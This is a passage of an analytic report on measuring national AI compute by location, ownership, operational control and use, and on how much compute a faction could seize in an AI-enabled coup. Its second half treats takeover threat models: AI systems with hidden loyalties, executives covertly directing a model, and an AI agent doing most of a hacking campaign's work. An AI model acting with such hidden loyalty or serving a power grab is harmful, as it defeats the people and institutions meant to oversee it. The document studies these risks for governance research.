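Smuggling changes China's total considerably. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's stock, China has about 2 million in total and 1.3 million without them. If the world stock is 15 million, China's share is about 13% with the smuggled chips and 9% without. Both shares would be lower if the world stock were larger, and the range of smuggling estimates is so wide that the 13% figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

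For every other country, the ownership data are nearly useless, because about a quarter of the world's Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not name individually. These include dozens of neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so an Indian neocloud and a French one are both counted under "Other".

### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales

Nvidia reports a "sovereign AI" category, which made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A reader could easily conclude that governments outside the United States own about 15% of the Nvidia chips sold that year.

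"Sovereign AI" is a marketing term without a clear definition. In practice it covers projects meant to give a country outside the United States more AI capability or independence. National governments usually promote these projects, but companies own them, and many of the owners are neoclouds. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations of its sovereign AI customers.

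Even as a measure of corporate ownership, the figure needs adjusting. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10% less per server than neoclouds do, so the sovereign customers' share of chips would be slightly below their share of revenue. Nvidia also describes where the customers are based, not where they install the machines or who runs them. A Singaporean customer could put its chips in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI thinks the sovereign category overlaps little with the hyperscalers' foreign data centers, but it isn't sure.

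The 15% still suggests that companies outside the United States and China are buying a significant number of chips and account for part of the large "Other" category in the ownership data.

### Who uses the chips

When people ask who has the most compute, they often mean who uses the most, but use isn't one of the three counting rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

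| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

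OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has published its power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have much wider intervals because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

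OpenAI comes first in this table but has almost no chips in the ownership data, which lists the same machines under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Adding the two datasets would therefore count those chips twice. Rental chains make accidental double counting easier. SpaceX, for example, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which also rents capacity to Anthropic.

Crediting chips to the tenant instead of the cloud company doesn't change these national totals much, because both are American. The choice would matter for China, which gets roughly a fifth of its compute from chips rented abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate, but the five developers in the table are all American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the dataset starts with American developers because its researchers know the American industry better, and that leading Chinese labs would belong in it too.

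The five companies together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, at most 41% of a world stock of 15 million or more. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended posts and advertisements, served universities, or sat uninstalled because their data centers were not ready. No user data exists for these chips, so nobody can yet compute a country's share of AI compute by use.

### Three levels of sovereignty

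*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, is the most direct comparison of the rules. They extended the earlier census from six public cloud companies to nine, which together have about 70% of the global market, and compared countries on three levels: territory, data center owners and chip vendors. They concluded that whether a country has "compute sovereignty" depends on which level one picks, and that the right level depends on what the country's government wants.

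The published results are clearest on territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions, including 132 with AI chips spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had chips suitable only for running them. The 2023 census found 101 regions with AI chips in 30 countries, but comparing the two counts is not a reliable way to measure growth because the later study includes three more companies. The later study also found that European providers such as OVHcloud count for little worldwide but play a "non-negligible role" in their own region. France or Germany could look more self-reliant on a map of providers within Europe than on a global ranking.

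None of the three levels measures operational control. At Larkfield, the invented campus, the territory is A and the chip vendor comes from E. The owner of the "data center" could be the property company from A, which owns the building, or the fund from B, which owns the chips. A census of cloud providers would presumably count the campus under C, because the cloud company from C has its name on the service. A, B and C therefore all have a claim at the data center ownership level, and C's is the strongest only because the method is based on the provider's brand.

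In the study's sample, the provider's nationality is a reasonable stand-in for the operator's, because the nine companies are large public cloud providers that usually own and run the chips. The approximation fails for sites that a local partner runs under a foreign brand, for chips that one cloud company leases from another, and for private clusters, which the census leaves out. These are the cases where a government most needs to know who holds the administrator accounts.

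### 775 data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues built the dataset closest to the operational control rule to find out how often foreign law could reach a data center through its operator. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and searched further by hand when it found nothing clear. They took their facts from the original news reports, government announcements and industry pages. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of investment. Since few projects have public chip counts, they used investment value as a proxy for compute.

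The table rearranges their results so that Chinese operators inside and outside China appear separately.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, inside China | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Chinese, elsewhere | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
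| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run few of the projects, but they run the expensive ones. In 26 countries in the sample, all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator was American. In eight it was all Chinese, and only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

The paper states that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment and that foreign operational control "may dominate in practice". The 53% combines the 48% operated by American companies and the 5% operated by Chinese companies. But four of those five Chinese percentage points are for data centers in China, where Chinese companies are domestic operators. Counting those four points as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15%.

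This small correction weakens the conclusion. A 53% share would give foreign operators a majority even if every unknown operator were domestic, but at 49% the domestic share could be as high as 51%. The paper's view is still the more likely one. Where the operator is known, foreign companies account for more than three times as much investment as domestic ones, and it would be odd if every unknown operator were domestic.

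The researchers' broad definition of an operator covers landlords such as Equinix as well as cloud companies such as Amazon, so an American landlord with French tenants counts the same as an American cloud company with French customers. Because the published shares don't separate the two, the 48% probably overstates American operational control in the narrower sense of holding the administrator accounts. The dataset is public, so someone could recode it by looking up what each American company does at each site.

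Investment is a rough measure of compute because some announcements include the chips and others don't. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networks, a billion dollars buys about 26 megawatts of data center with the chips in it. The same billion buys about 83 megawatts if the announcement covers only the building and its power supply, with tenants supplying the chips. Two projects with the same price could differ threefold in capacity. Investment totals would therefore tend to understate the capacity of landlords, whatever their nationality, relative to that of hyperscalers that announce buildings and chips together.

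The search question may also have skewed the sample. Projects described as sovereign are likely to have government backing and local partners, while an ordinary Amazon expansion in Frankfurt may never get that label. This would understate the American share, whereas the landlord problem would overstate it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

The sample includes planned projects, and about 12% of all projects and 30% of those in Malaysia had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the sample lacks the largest recent projects. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, at $38 billion, would add more than a tenth to the sample's $360 billion total for projects outside the United States.

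### How much compute American law could reach

Richardson and colleagues used the 48% for a bolder estimate, that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They took 54% of capacity as standing in the United States, which leaves 46% abroad, and assumed that American companies run 48% of that:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

With the 56% for AI projects, the result is 0.80. Both calculations treat every unknown operator as non-American. If all the unknown operators were American, the share abroad would be 84% and the total 0.93. If 75% of them by value were American, as among the known operators, the total would be about 0.89. So 76% is the lowest figure the paper's data allow, although it looks like a central estimate. Richardson and colleagues say it could still be too high, because they found little public data on Chinese data centers.

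The 54% figure affects the total more than the unknown operators do. It comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, and is the US share of hyperscale data center capacity, including ordinary servers. Epoch AI's customs estimate covers only AI chips and puts 72% of them, measured by compute, in the United States. Replacing 54% with 72% raises the total from 76% to 85%.

China needs separate treatment, because its share of the world's AI compute is larger than its share of the 775-project sample. Of the 28% of AI compute outside the United States, about 10 points are in China and 18 elsewhere. Suppose American companies run none of China's. Leaving out the Chinese operators inside China, American companies account for 48 of the remaining 96 points of investment in the sample, or half:

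0.72 + (0.18 × 0.50) = 0.81

If every unknown operator were American, the US share would be 84 of 96 points, or 88%. The range of 81 to 88% is narrower than the original 76 to 93%, mainly because there is less AI compute abroad to be uncertain about.

The ownership data allow a loose check on the sample's figure. If American companies owned about 80% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and 69% of the total was in the United States, American-owned chips abroad made up about 11% of the total. That is roughly half of the 21% located outside both the United States and China, which is close to the sample's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since an error of three percentage points in either share would put the result well below or above half. But the two calculations use different evidence on companies, one from chip sales and the other from news about building projects.

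All these totals also mix two rules. They count a data center in Virginia as American because of its location, whoever runs it, and one in Dublin as American because of its operator. If Ireland's total were calculated the same way, it would include the Dublin chips too, and the countries' shares would add up to more than 100%. Converting the 81% to a share based on operational control alone would mean subtracting the chips that foreign companies run in the United States. Nobody has measured those, but there are probably few, so the difference may be a point or two.

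China's total barely changes under the same method. Chinese companies ran 1% of the investment in the sample outside their own country, which adds about 0.2 points to the 10% of AI compute located in China. That is surely too low now that Alibaba Cloud alone has six data centers in Malaysia, and Richardson and colleagues also expect their Chinese figures to be underestimates.

### The same countries under each rule

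For the United States, the location rule gives the lowest figure and the operational control rule the highest, but they differ by only about ten points. For countries like Malaysia, which host foreign companies' chips, almost all of the total could depend on the rule. These countries also have no published shares. A blank in the table means that none of the datasets above gives a figure or supports a calculation. The first column counts regions with AI chips out of 101 in October 2023, and the location column gives the share of compute supplied since 2022. The ownership column refers to the end of 2025, and the use column covers only the five developers listed earlier.

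| Country | Cloud regions with AI chips | Location | Ownership | Operational control | Use by leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 72% | At least 71%, probably about 80% | About 81–88% | At most 41% |
| China | 27 | About 10% | At most 9%, or 13% with smuggled chips | About 10%, probably more | |
| Malaysia | 1 | | | | |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | | | | |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | | | American firms ahead of Chinese ones, no share | |
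| India | 3 | | | | |

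## Which count bears on a takeover by a domestic faction

All these totals are for whole countries, but a faction plotting a takeover starts with only what its own members control, such as a regiment, a ministry, a block of shares or a set of administrator accounts. How much compute it could then use depends on who would obey it, and for how long.

### Why writers on coups care about compute

Anyone trying to seize power illegally normally needs many helpers, including soldiers to hold buildings, officials to pay salaries, and technicians to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could weaken this check by doing the helpers' work for a small group. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with the lead author, discusses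 coups by heads of government separately from coups by companies. This distinction is useful for compute too, because a president and a chief executive start with very different kinds of control over a data center.

Compute matters to the argument because it limits how much work AI can do at once. A model is a file that any number of people can copy, but every running copy occupies chips. With a capable model and a few dozen chips, a faction would be able to do roughly the work of a small office, and with a hundred thousand chips it might be able to do roughly the work of a ministry.

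*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, summarises three risk factors named by Forethought. An AI system could be loyal to a single person or institution. It could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to uphold the law while it advances someone's interests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that outperforms humans at things like strategy and weapons development. Exclusive access is the factor most closely tied to compute. No count by location, owner or operator would reveal a hidden loyalty, because the faction's work would run on other people's machines.

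The post responds to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding security flaws. It mainly argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the number of people a plot needs to cause targeted disruption. Another short post, *ai enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, predicts that the danger will appear first in states that consume advanced AI without producing it. Neither post addresses how many chips the plotters would need or where those chips would be.

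### From power to use to a smaller count

The case for discounting foreign-run data centers goes like this:

1. A faction that wants AI to do its work needs the power to use a data center. The power to stop one is not enough.
2. Using a data center against opposition takes the cooperation of everyone who supplies a necessary part, from electricity to administrator accounts, or a substitute for whoever refuses.
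3. Soldiers who hold the site get only some of those parts.
4. So capacity that a foreign company runs adds less to a faction's reach than a count by location suggests.

The conclusion also assumes that the parts soldiers can't get are held abroad by the foreign operator, and that the operator will refuse to supply them. Both assumptions are often reasonable, and most of the disagreement is about when they fail.

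A domestic company can refuse a faction too. Larsen & Toubro could turn down a group of Indian officers just as Microsoft could, so its capacity isn't automatically the faction's. The conclusion mentions foreigners because a domestic company has more to lose by refusing. Its directors, engineers and bank accounts are mostly inside the country, where the police can arrest people and the courts can freeze money.

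### When stopping is enough

Coup plotters have often cared more about silencing things than about running them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do, so as to end up on the winning side. Whoever controls what the officers hear can make one outcome look certain. A commenter on the May 2026 post applies this to AI, comparing an unreleased model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, when officers under Muammar Gaddafi took power.

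When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, a few armed soldiers shut down the internet in a few hours. They went to telecoms companies' facilities before dawn and ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch it off, The New York Times reported later that month. Some also cut cables without knowing what they were cutting.

Getting the networks to do what the army wanted took much longer. Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of the country's largest mobile networks, said later in 2021 that it was leaving and cited pressure to switch on interception equipment as a reason. The sale of its Myanmar business went through in March 2022, nearly fourteen months after the coup, and a local company that press reports linked to the military took a majority stake. The army had an easier time with Mytel, a rival network it already partly owned. Myanmar is fairly good evidence that a faction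 can shut down a network faster than it can use it for its own purposes, and that how easily it can use the network depends on who operates it.

A foreign operator can't take a phone network's business elsewhere, because the masts and customers are in the country and local staff run the network. But a cloud company can serve an AI data center's customers from another site, so it can more easily refuse a faction's demands.

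In Turkey, plotters in the armed forces failed even to stop the broadcasts they targeted. On the night of 15 July 2016, they attacked the ground station of Türksat, the state satellite operator, near Ankara, to take television channels off the air. Two employees died. Private channels kept broadcasting, and President Erdoğan used a video call to one of them, CNN Türk, to summon people onto the streets. The plotters forced a presenter at the state broadcaster to read their statement, but the coup collapsed within a day.

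Türksat shows that soldiers may achieve little at a technical site when they are short of time and the staff don't help. It is weaker evidence about data centers, because television can reach viewers by several routes, while a data hall stops when it loses power. The presenter's case shows that coercion can work for a brief, simple task that needs only one person, such as reading a page aloud, but a computing job that lasts weeks needs many people to keep cooperating.

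A faction would gain little by switching off an AI data center unless its opponents depended on that site. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so losing it could hurt a government under attack. But the government's AI services may run in another country. In that case, holding every data center in Johor, Malaysia, would not cut off the government's access. Cutting the country's outside network links would, and a faction could do that even in a country with no AI data centers.

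Disruption also needs little compute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. No public model could finish that attack at the time. By July the strongest closed models completed a different simulated intrusion, with 32 steps, six or seven times in ten. Those tests used networks without real defenders, so they probably overstate the models' abilities. Even so, a plot that depends on a few well-timed attacks does not need its own data center.

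The first premise therefore holds for only some plots. A faction that wants AI to replace thousands of officials or analysts must be able to use a lot of compute for a long time. Causing a day of confusion doesn't require this, and the number of chips in the country hardly matters for such a plot. The location rule is about right for measuring how much compute a faction could switch off.

### Permission the faction already has

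The second premise concerns using compute despite opposition. A faction that has not yet revealed itself may face none, because the people who supply its electricity and accounts don't know what they are helping with. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic did not want to take part, and it detected the campaign that September. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

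Operators can see roughly how much compute a customer uses but usually not what for, so a ministry or company involved in a coup plot could rent capacity like any other customer. It would keep that capacity until the operator learned of the plot, and operators who disapproved would probably cut it off once the coup became public. Rented compute is therefore most useful to a faction during planning, when the faction also has to avoid renting enough to attract questions.

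A contract may also give a state a share of a data center. Suppose country A had leased its port land at Larkfield on condition that a tenth of the machines served A's public bodies. A faction that took over the responsible ministry would inherit 12,400 H100-equivalents with working accounts, without sending soldiers. Real arrangements can be looser. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of Stargate Norway, in which the partners say they will "work to provide priority access" to Norway's AI ecosystem. That is a statement of intent about start-ups and researchers, and it would give a minister little to seize.

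How much control a reserved share of compute gives a state depends on who administers it. If the share is a quota on the cloud company's own system, the company can close the account. Yew and colleagues note that providers can cut off their clients, and one of their examples is Microsoft ending an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. If the state has separate machines with its own administrators, nobody abroad can cut off access that way, and whoever controls those administrators can use the machines. A contract that says "10% for the government" can describe either arrangement, so an analyst would need to read the clauses on administration before counting that share as the state's.

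Laws can also concentrate the power to decide who uses compute. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that giving governments more authority to allocate compute would give powerful actors more reason to capture that authority, that remote kill switches can introduce security risks, and that detailed records of who has compute could attract bad actors. At the time, they described control over computing as fairly widely distributed. A licensing office that can assign chips to users in an emergency may be sensible under a lawful government, but it would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an unlawful one.

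### What force gets from the people on site

Soldiers can threaten technicians, and in Myanmar the technicians did as they were told, so the third premise has to allow for coercion. A faction that takes the site by force gets the building, the electricity and whatever the staff there can do under threat.

Local staff at a hyperscaler's site abroad may be able to do little more than replace parts, so a faction that threatens a technician in Johor can't get an administrator account that the technician never had. The same threat could give the faction much more control at a site where a local company runs the machines with local engineers. The argument therefore depends on where the administrators live as well as on the company's nationality. An American company with its main engineering office in the host country would be more exposed than the operational control rule implies.

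Skilled work under threat is also hard to supervise. Anyone can see whether a network has been switched off, but keeping a large cluster busy involves constant small decisions about faults and priorities. An officer who doesn't understand those decisions can't easily tell a real problem from deliberate delay. Still, people obey for long periods when their families are nearby. There is no tested case of a large AI cluster running under armed coercion, so the size of this effect is a guess.

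A faction that can issue orders in the state's name can bypass the technicians and put pressure on the company. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. A faction would claim to be exercising those powers. A company's lawyers might spend the first days after a coup working out whether the ministry's orders still came from the government. Some companies would comply in the meantime to protect their staff, while others would shut the site down remotely for the same reason.

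### Holding on for months, and Iran's oil

The third premise becomes even weaker over time. A faction that lasts beyond its first week can hire engineers, install other software and bring in a new operator, as any lawful owner would after a contract ended. Iranian oil is the best-known case of a state trying to run a technical industry after the foreigners left.

Iran's parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalise the country's oil industry, which the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company ran. The last British staff left the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, in early October. Iran's output fell from roughly 240 million barrels in 1950 to around 10 million in 1952.

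Much of the fall came from a boycott, so those numbers do not prove that Iran could not manage without the technicians. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue buyers, and the other large companies declined to ship the oil. Iranian staff kept part of the refinery going for the home market. The episode shows that a foreign company can stop most of an industry by leaving and taking its customers with it, but it is weaker evidence of how much the local staff could have run.

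There is better evidence on skills in the years around it. Yew and colleagues cite historical work showing that Europeans and Americans held the positions of authority in BP's Persian Gulf operations in the 1950s, while locals did manual work. British oil companies trained workers more to raise productivity than to prepare them to run the business. Oil states still depended on foreign expertise after nationalising production, because they had mostly learned to operate one vendor's machinery. This seems much like the position of technicians who can swap a server but have no access to the software that allocates it.

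After the coup of August 1953, which Britain and the United States supported, a consortium of Western companies took over running Iran's oil industry in 1954, while Iran kept formal ownership. Counting by ownership would have credited the industry to Iran, while counting by operational control would have credited it to the consortium companies' home countries. Yew and colleagues quote a similar verdict on the oil contracts of the 1970s, which gave producing countries formal control but only "token authority" unless they could scrutinise the companies' operations.

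A faction that seized AI compute would be better placed than Iran was with its oil in one way and worse placed in others. Iran needed tankers and foreign buyers, whereas a faction could use a data center's output on the spot, so a boycott by customers would not hurt it. But an oil well doesn't need a foreign company's control plane, and it keeps producing for decades, while AI chips lose their value within years and break in large numbers. Yew and colleagues note that oil is tied to its location. A cloud company can rebuild its capacity elsewhere, so it has less reason than an oil company to come back and negotiate. Iran also had an elected parliament behind the takeover and more than two years to make it work, whereas many factions would have weeks.

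Software, at least, is becoming easier to replace. When Anthropic or OpenAI withholds a model, a faction can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, scheduled the full release of its Kimi K3 for July 2026. A joint British and American assessment found that K3 finished the 32-step intrusion once in ten attempts, well behind the closed models, but no developer could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski think small states can control where and how a model runs but cannot train new models at the leaders' pace. A faction could therefore do without the AI developers' consent, but it would still need working machines.

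This suggests that the discount on foreign-run capacity should shrink the longer a faction holds power, so a single percentage can't cover the whole period. In the first days, the faction could use almost none of the hardware at a site whose administrators abroad refused to cooperate. After a year, it might be running a good part of that hardware with new software, except for machines that had failed and that nobody would replace.

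### When the foreign operator takes a side

The conclusion that foreign-run capacity counts for less assumes that the foreign operator would rather shut the site down than help a domestic faction. *ai enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* challenges this assumption, warning that a foreign company or government might work with a small domestic group in exchange for minerals, market access or political support.

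The post offers two precedents. The United Fruit Company, an American firm with large landholdings in Guatemala, contributed to a seizure of power there. More recently, The Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders, which Huawei denied. Neither case involved AI compute, and the Huawei technicians allegedly helped people already in office. But the cases show that a foreign company's interests can coincide with those of a ruling group, and that a company can behave abroad in ways that would end its executives' careers at home.

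If the operator joins the takeover, the discount no longer applies, and the location count is too low because the operator can add machines in other countries. A friendly cloud company could let a faction in a state with no AI data centers use a cluster in Virginia or Johor. The post also argues that a model's refusals protect people unevenly. It mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, in which the company insisted on protection for Americans that did not extend to people elsewhere. The post's conclusion that coups of this kind *will* start in poorer countries seems too strong, but they could.

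But the operator's home government can overrule it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. The directive concerned security and affected ordinary customers, but a faction abroad that relied on an American service would face the same risk, and US officials would have a much better reason to act.

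Counting compute by location also understates a faction's reach when the faction rents chips abroad without a partner. A ruling group in a small state could use a company's name to rent a few thousand chips located in another country and owned by someone else. The November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed mainly at Chinese customers and would probably not cover this. In a dependent state, the attitudes of the US and Chinese governments and a few cloud companies could therefore matter more to a faction than domestic megawatts of compute.

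### Officers, ministers, families and executives

The four kinds of faction begin with different parts of a data center. The table gives the usual case and leaves out help from abroad.

| Faction | What it holds at the outset | What it usually lacks | Compute it could most easily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army officers | Soldiers, the ground, the armed forces' own accounts | Commercial operators' accounts and engineers | Systems that the military runs itself |
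| Ministers | Legal orders, permits, government accounts, any reserved share | Companies' cooperation once courts or the public object | State-run systems and capacity that the state already rents |
| Branch of a ruling family | Shares, board seats, posts in the security services | Agreement from rival branches and foreign suppliers | Sites run by a company that the branch controls |
| Company executives | Administrator accounts, the control plane, allocation of machines | Police, courts, often the building and the grid | The company's own machines, at home and abroad |

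Military officers come closest to controlling compute in the way the location rule suggests, but they gain the least from it. They could shut down nearly all the compute in the country but use very little of it, except where the armed forces have disconnected systems with cleared staff. Those systems are small compared with the commercial campuses, but their administrators are used to taking orders from officers.

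Ministers who join a takeover can request compute through normal government channels. An operator that would refuse a colonel may comply with a letter from the ministry that licenses it, especially if the letter arrives before anyone has noticed a coup. A head of government who refuses to leave office has an even stronger position, because the government already has accounts and contracts with the operator, which is used to following its instructions. Ministers lose much of this advantage once a court rules against them or a foreign operator's home government gets involved.

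A branch of a ruling family may have both wealth and armed forces, and if the national AI company answers to that branch, a few people might have both ownership and operational control of its compute. The ownership rule is most useful here because it traces the shares that let the branch appoint the managers, though it doesn't show whether a rival branch would contest the appointment. Foreign suppliers are the main obstacle to a takeover, since a company that depends on continued shipments of American chips has accepted conditions that a coup would probably breach.

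Executives have the shortest path to using compute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually turn it to their own ends. They don't need force, because executives already allocate the company's machines to projects. The right count for this faction is therefore the compute the company has under its operational control at all its sites, in every country.

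Executives at an AI company may not control the compute it uses. A cloud company could close OpenAI's or Anthropic's account, but Google and Meta run most of the compute they use. Any company also depends on a government that can arrest its directors and on engineers who may notice and talk. A coalition of ministers and executives is therefore more worrying than either group alone. The ministers can keep the police away and the electricity on while the executives run the machines, and at a campus owned by a hyperscaler the two groups would together control nearly everything needed to operate it. Perhaps a dozen people would have to agree, though many more would have to miss it or go along.

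### Which states are exposed

A commenter on the post about Mythos guesses that three things would make a state vulnerable: a weak administration, digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical points or foreign systems, and weak civilian control of the military. These guesses can be compared with the counts.

A weak administration makes a coup easier but makes the compute harder to use, because a state with few capable officials probably also has few engineers who could take over a cluster. Weak civilian control of the army mostly increases a faction's power to shut the compute down. If a country's chips are concentrated in a few sites, one military unit could hold most of them. Splitting a campus into smaller sites, as the UAE reportedly plans to do, wouldn't help if the same administrator accounts still covered all of them.

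Countries differ most in who operates the machines. In Malaysia, foreign companies operate much of the important capacity, so a faction there might nominally control a large total but be able to use very little of it in the first weeks. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have national companies with close ties to the state, so a faction could more easily gain control of the same number of chips, though the US supervises the most advanced ones. India's domestic capacity belongs to several competing private groups, and a faction would have to win over or overpower each one separately. Chinese companies run most of the capacity in China, so little of it would be protected if foreign operators refused to cooperate with a faction. But a faction that took power there could lose access to the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

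Changes of government also matter to the foreign companies. Brookings argues that the risk of building abroad depends on who operates the facility, what work it does and how closely the host's aims match Washington's. A coup can change the host's aims overnight. The police who guard the facility may then take orders from someone else, even though the contracts and the operator's nationality stay the same.

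### The United States at home and abroad

The argument for discounting foreign-operated compute applies least to the United States, which has the most compute. Counts by location, ownership and operational control give nearly the same total there, and hardly any foreign operators are present who could refuse to cooperate with a faction in Washington. The faction would still have to overcome domestic resistance from courts, Congress, state governments, company boards and the engineers who hold the accounts.

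The directive of June 2026 showed that the federal government can stop a company's service quickly. The Commerce Department needed no soldiers or administrator accounts, because Anthropic switched the models off itself. The episode is poor evidence that the government could make a company run work it objected to, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests that companies do sometimes resist. How long a company would resist a president who had stopped obeying the courts depends on American institutions and can't be determined from a register of data centers.

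An American faction might also reach compute at overseas sites run by American companies. If the American share of the world's AI compute, counted by operational control, is 81 to 88%, these sites make up roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of it. The companies' executives could direct this capacity from headquarters, and a faction in the federal government could try to direct it through those executives.

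If an American president stayed in power illegally, a host country such as Ireland or Malaysia could still cut the electricity to American data centers on its territory. Two factions can also have access to the same chips. A Malaysian faction might use the chips in Johor after months of work, while an American faction might use them almost immediately if Malaysia left the power on. Figures for different countries' factions can therefore add up to more than the world's total compute, so they are not shares of it.

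## Estimating how much compute a faction could use

An estimate of how much compute a faction could use has to start from individual sites. One workable procedure has two stages. First, a researcher uses reports to record the facts about each site in a standard format. Experts then judge how likely a named faction would be to use each site, or stop it from operating, within a set period. Keeping the stages separate lets critics who reject the judgements still use the facts.

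### Recording each site

Every site gets one row with seven entries.

| Entry | What the coder writes down | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Megawatts of IT power now running, or H100-equivalents if known | Using planned or facility power |
| Host country | Where the chips stand | Trusting import records alone |
| Ultimate parent of the chip owner | The company or state at the top of the chain | Naming the owner of the building |
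| Operator | Whoever holds the administrator accounts | Naming the landlord or an investor |
| Tenant | Whoever decides what the chips compute | Stopping at a company that resells the capacity |
| Location of the control plane | The country it runs in and the country its administrators work from | Assuming that it is on site |
| Confidence grade | How good the evidence is for the weakest entry | Grading the row by its best-documented entry |

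The operator entry needs the most checking. Richardson and colleagues treated well-known cloud companies as operators by default, but reviewed each case by hand because a company may only have supplied money or hardware to a site.

Researchers who count coups have long dealt with doubtful cases, and several of their methods also suit counts of data centers. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 possible coup events. They found no evidence for 171 of these and could not match another 139 to a specific event, usually because the earlier dataset gave only a year. Their final dataset has 457 attempts, but they also published the full candidate list, with a source for each verified case and flags for "no evidence" and "unclear". A coder of data centers should keep and flag doubtful rows too, so that readers can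 tell a site the coder rejected from one the coder never found.

Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, sort coups into successful, attempted, plotted and alleged, and say they are less confident that each successive list is complete. Four similar grades would be enough for data centers: documented (a contract, filing or regulator names the party), reported (two independent news reports agree), inferred (the coder reasons from what is usual at such sites) and unknown.

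The word "independent" in the second grade is hard to apply. Powell and Thyne tested for bias by checking whether unverifiable events clustered in some regions, and found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) point out in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that this test would miss a bias shared by the earlier datasets if they used the same Western newspapers. Similarly, two articles that repeat one company's press release are a single source.

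Ben Hammou and colleagues also checked Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia in detail. They found that Western sources covered successful coups well, but that plots and rumours often appeared only in regional scholarship. Similarly, large American campuses are widely reported, but a ministry's own cluster may appear only in a local-language tender, even though it is probably the site that a faction could use most easily.

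Entries also go out of date. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026, publishes numbered versions of its data. Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2025) record in the version history of *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* that they reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil as a conspiracy. Data centers change hands more often than coups are reclassified, so each row needs a date.

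### Two probabilities and two sums

For each site, the experts estimate the chance p that the faction could run its own work there within the period, and the chance d that it could stop the site from operating in that time. Both assume that the takeover has begun and that the faction tries to do these things, so neither measures how likely a coup is.

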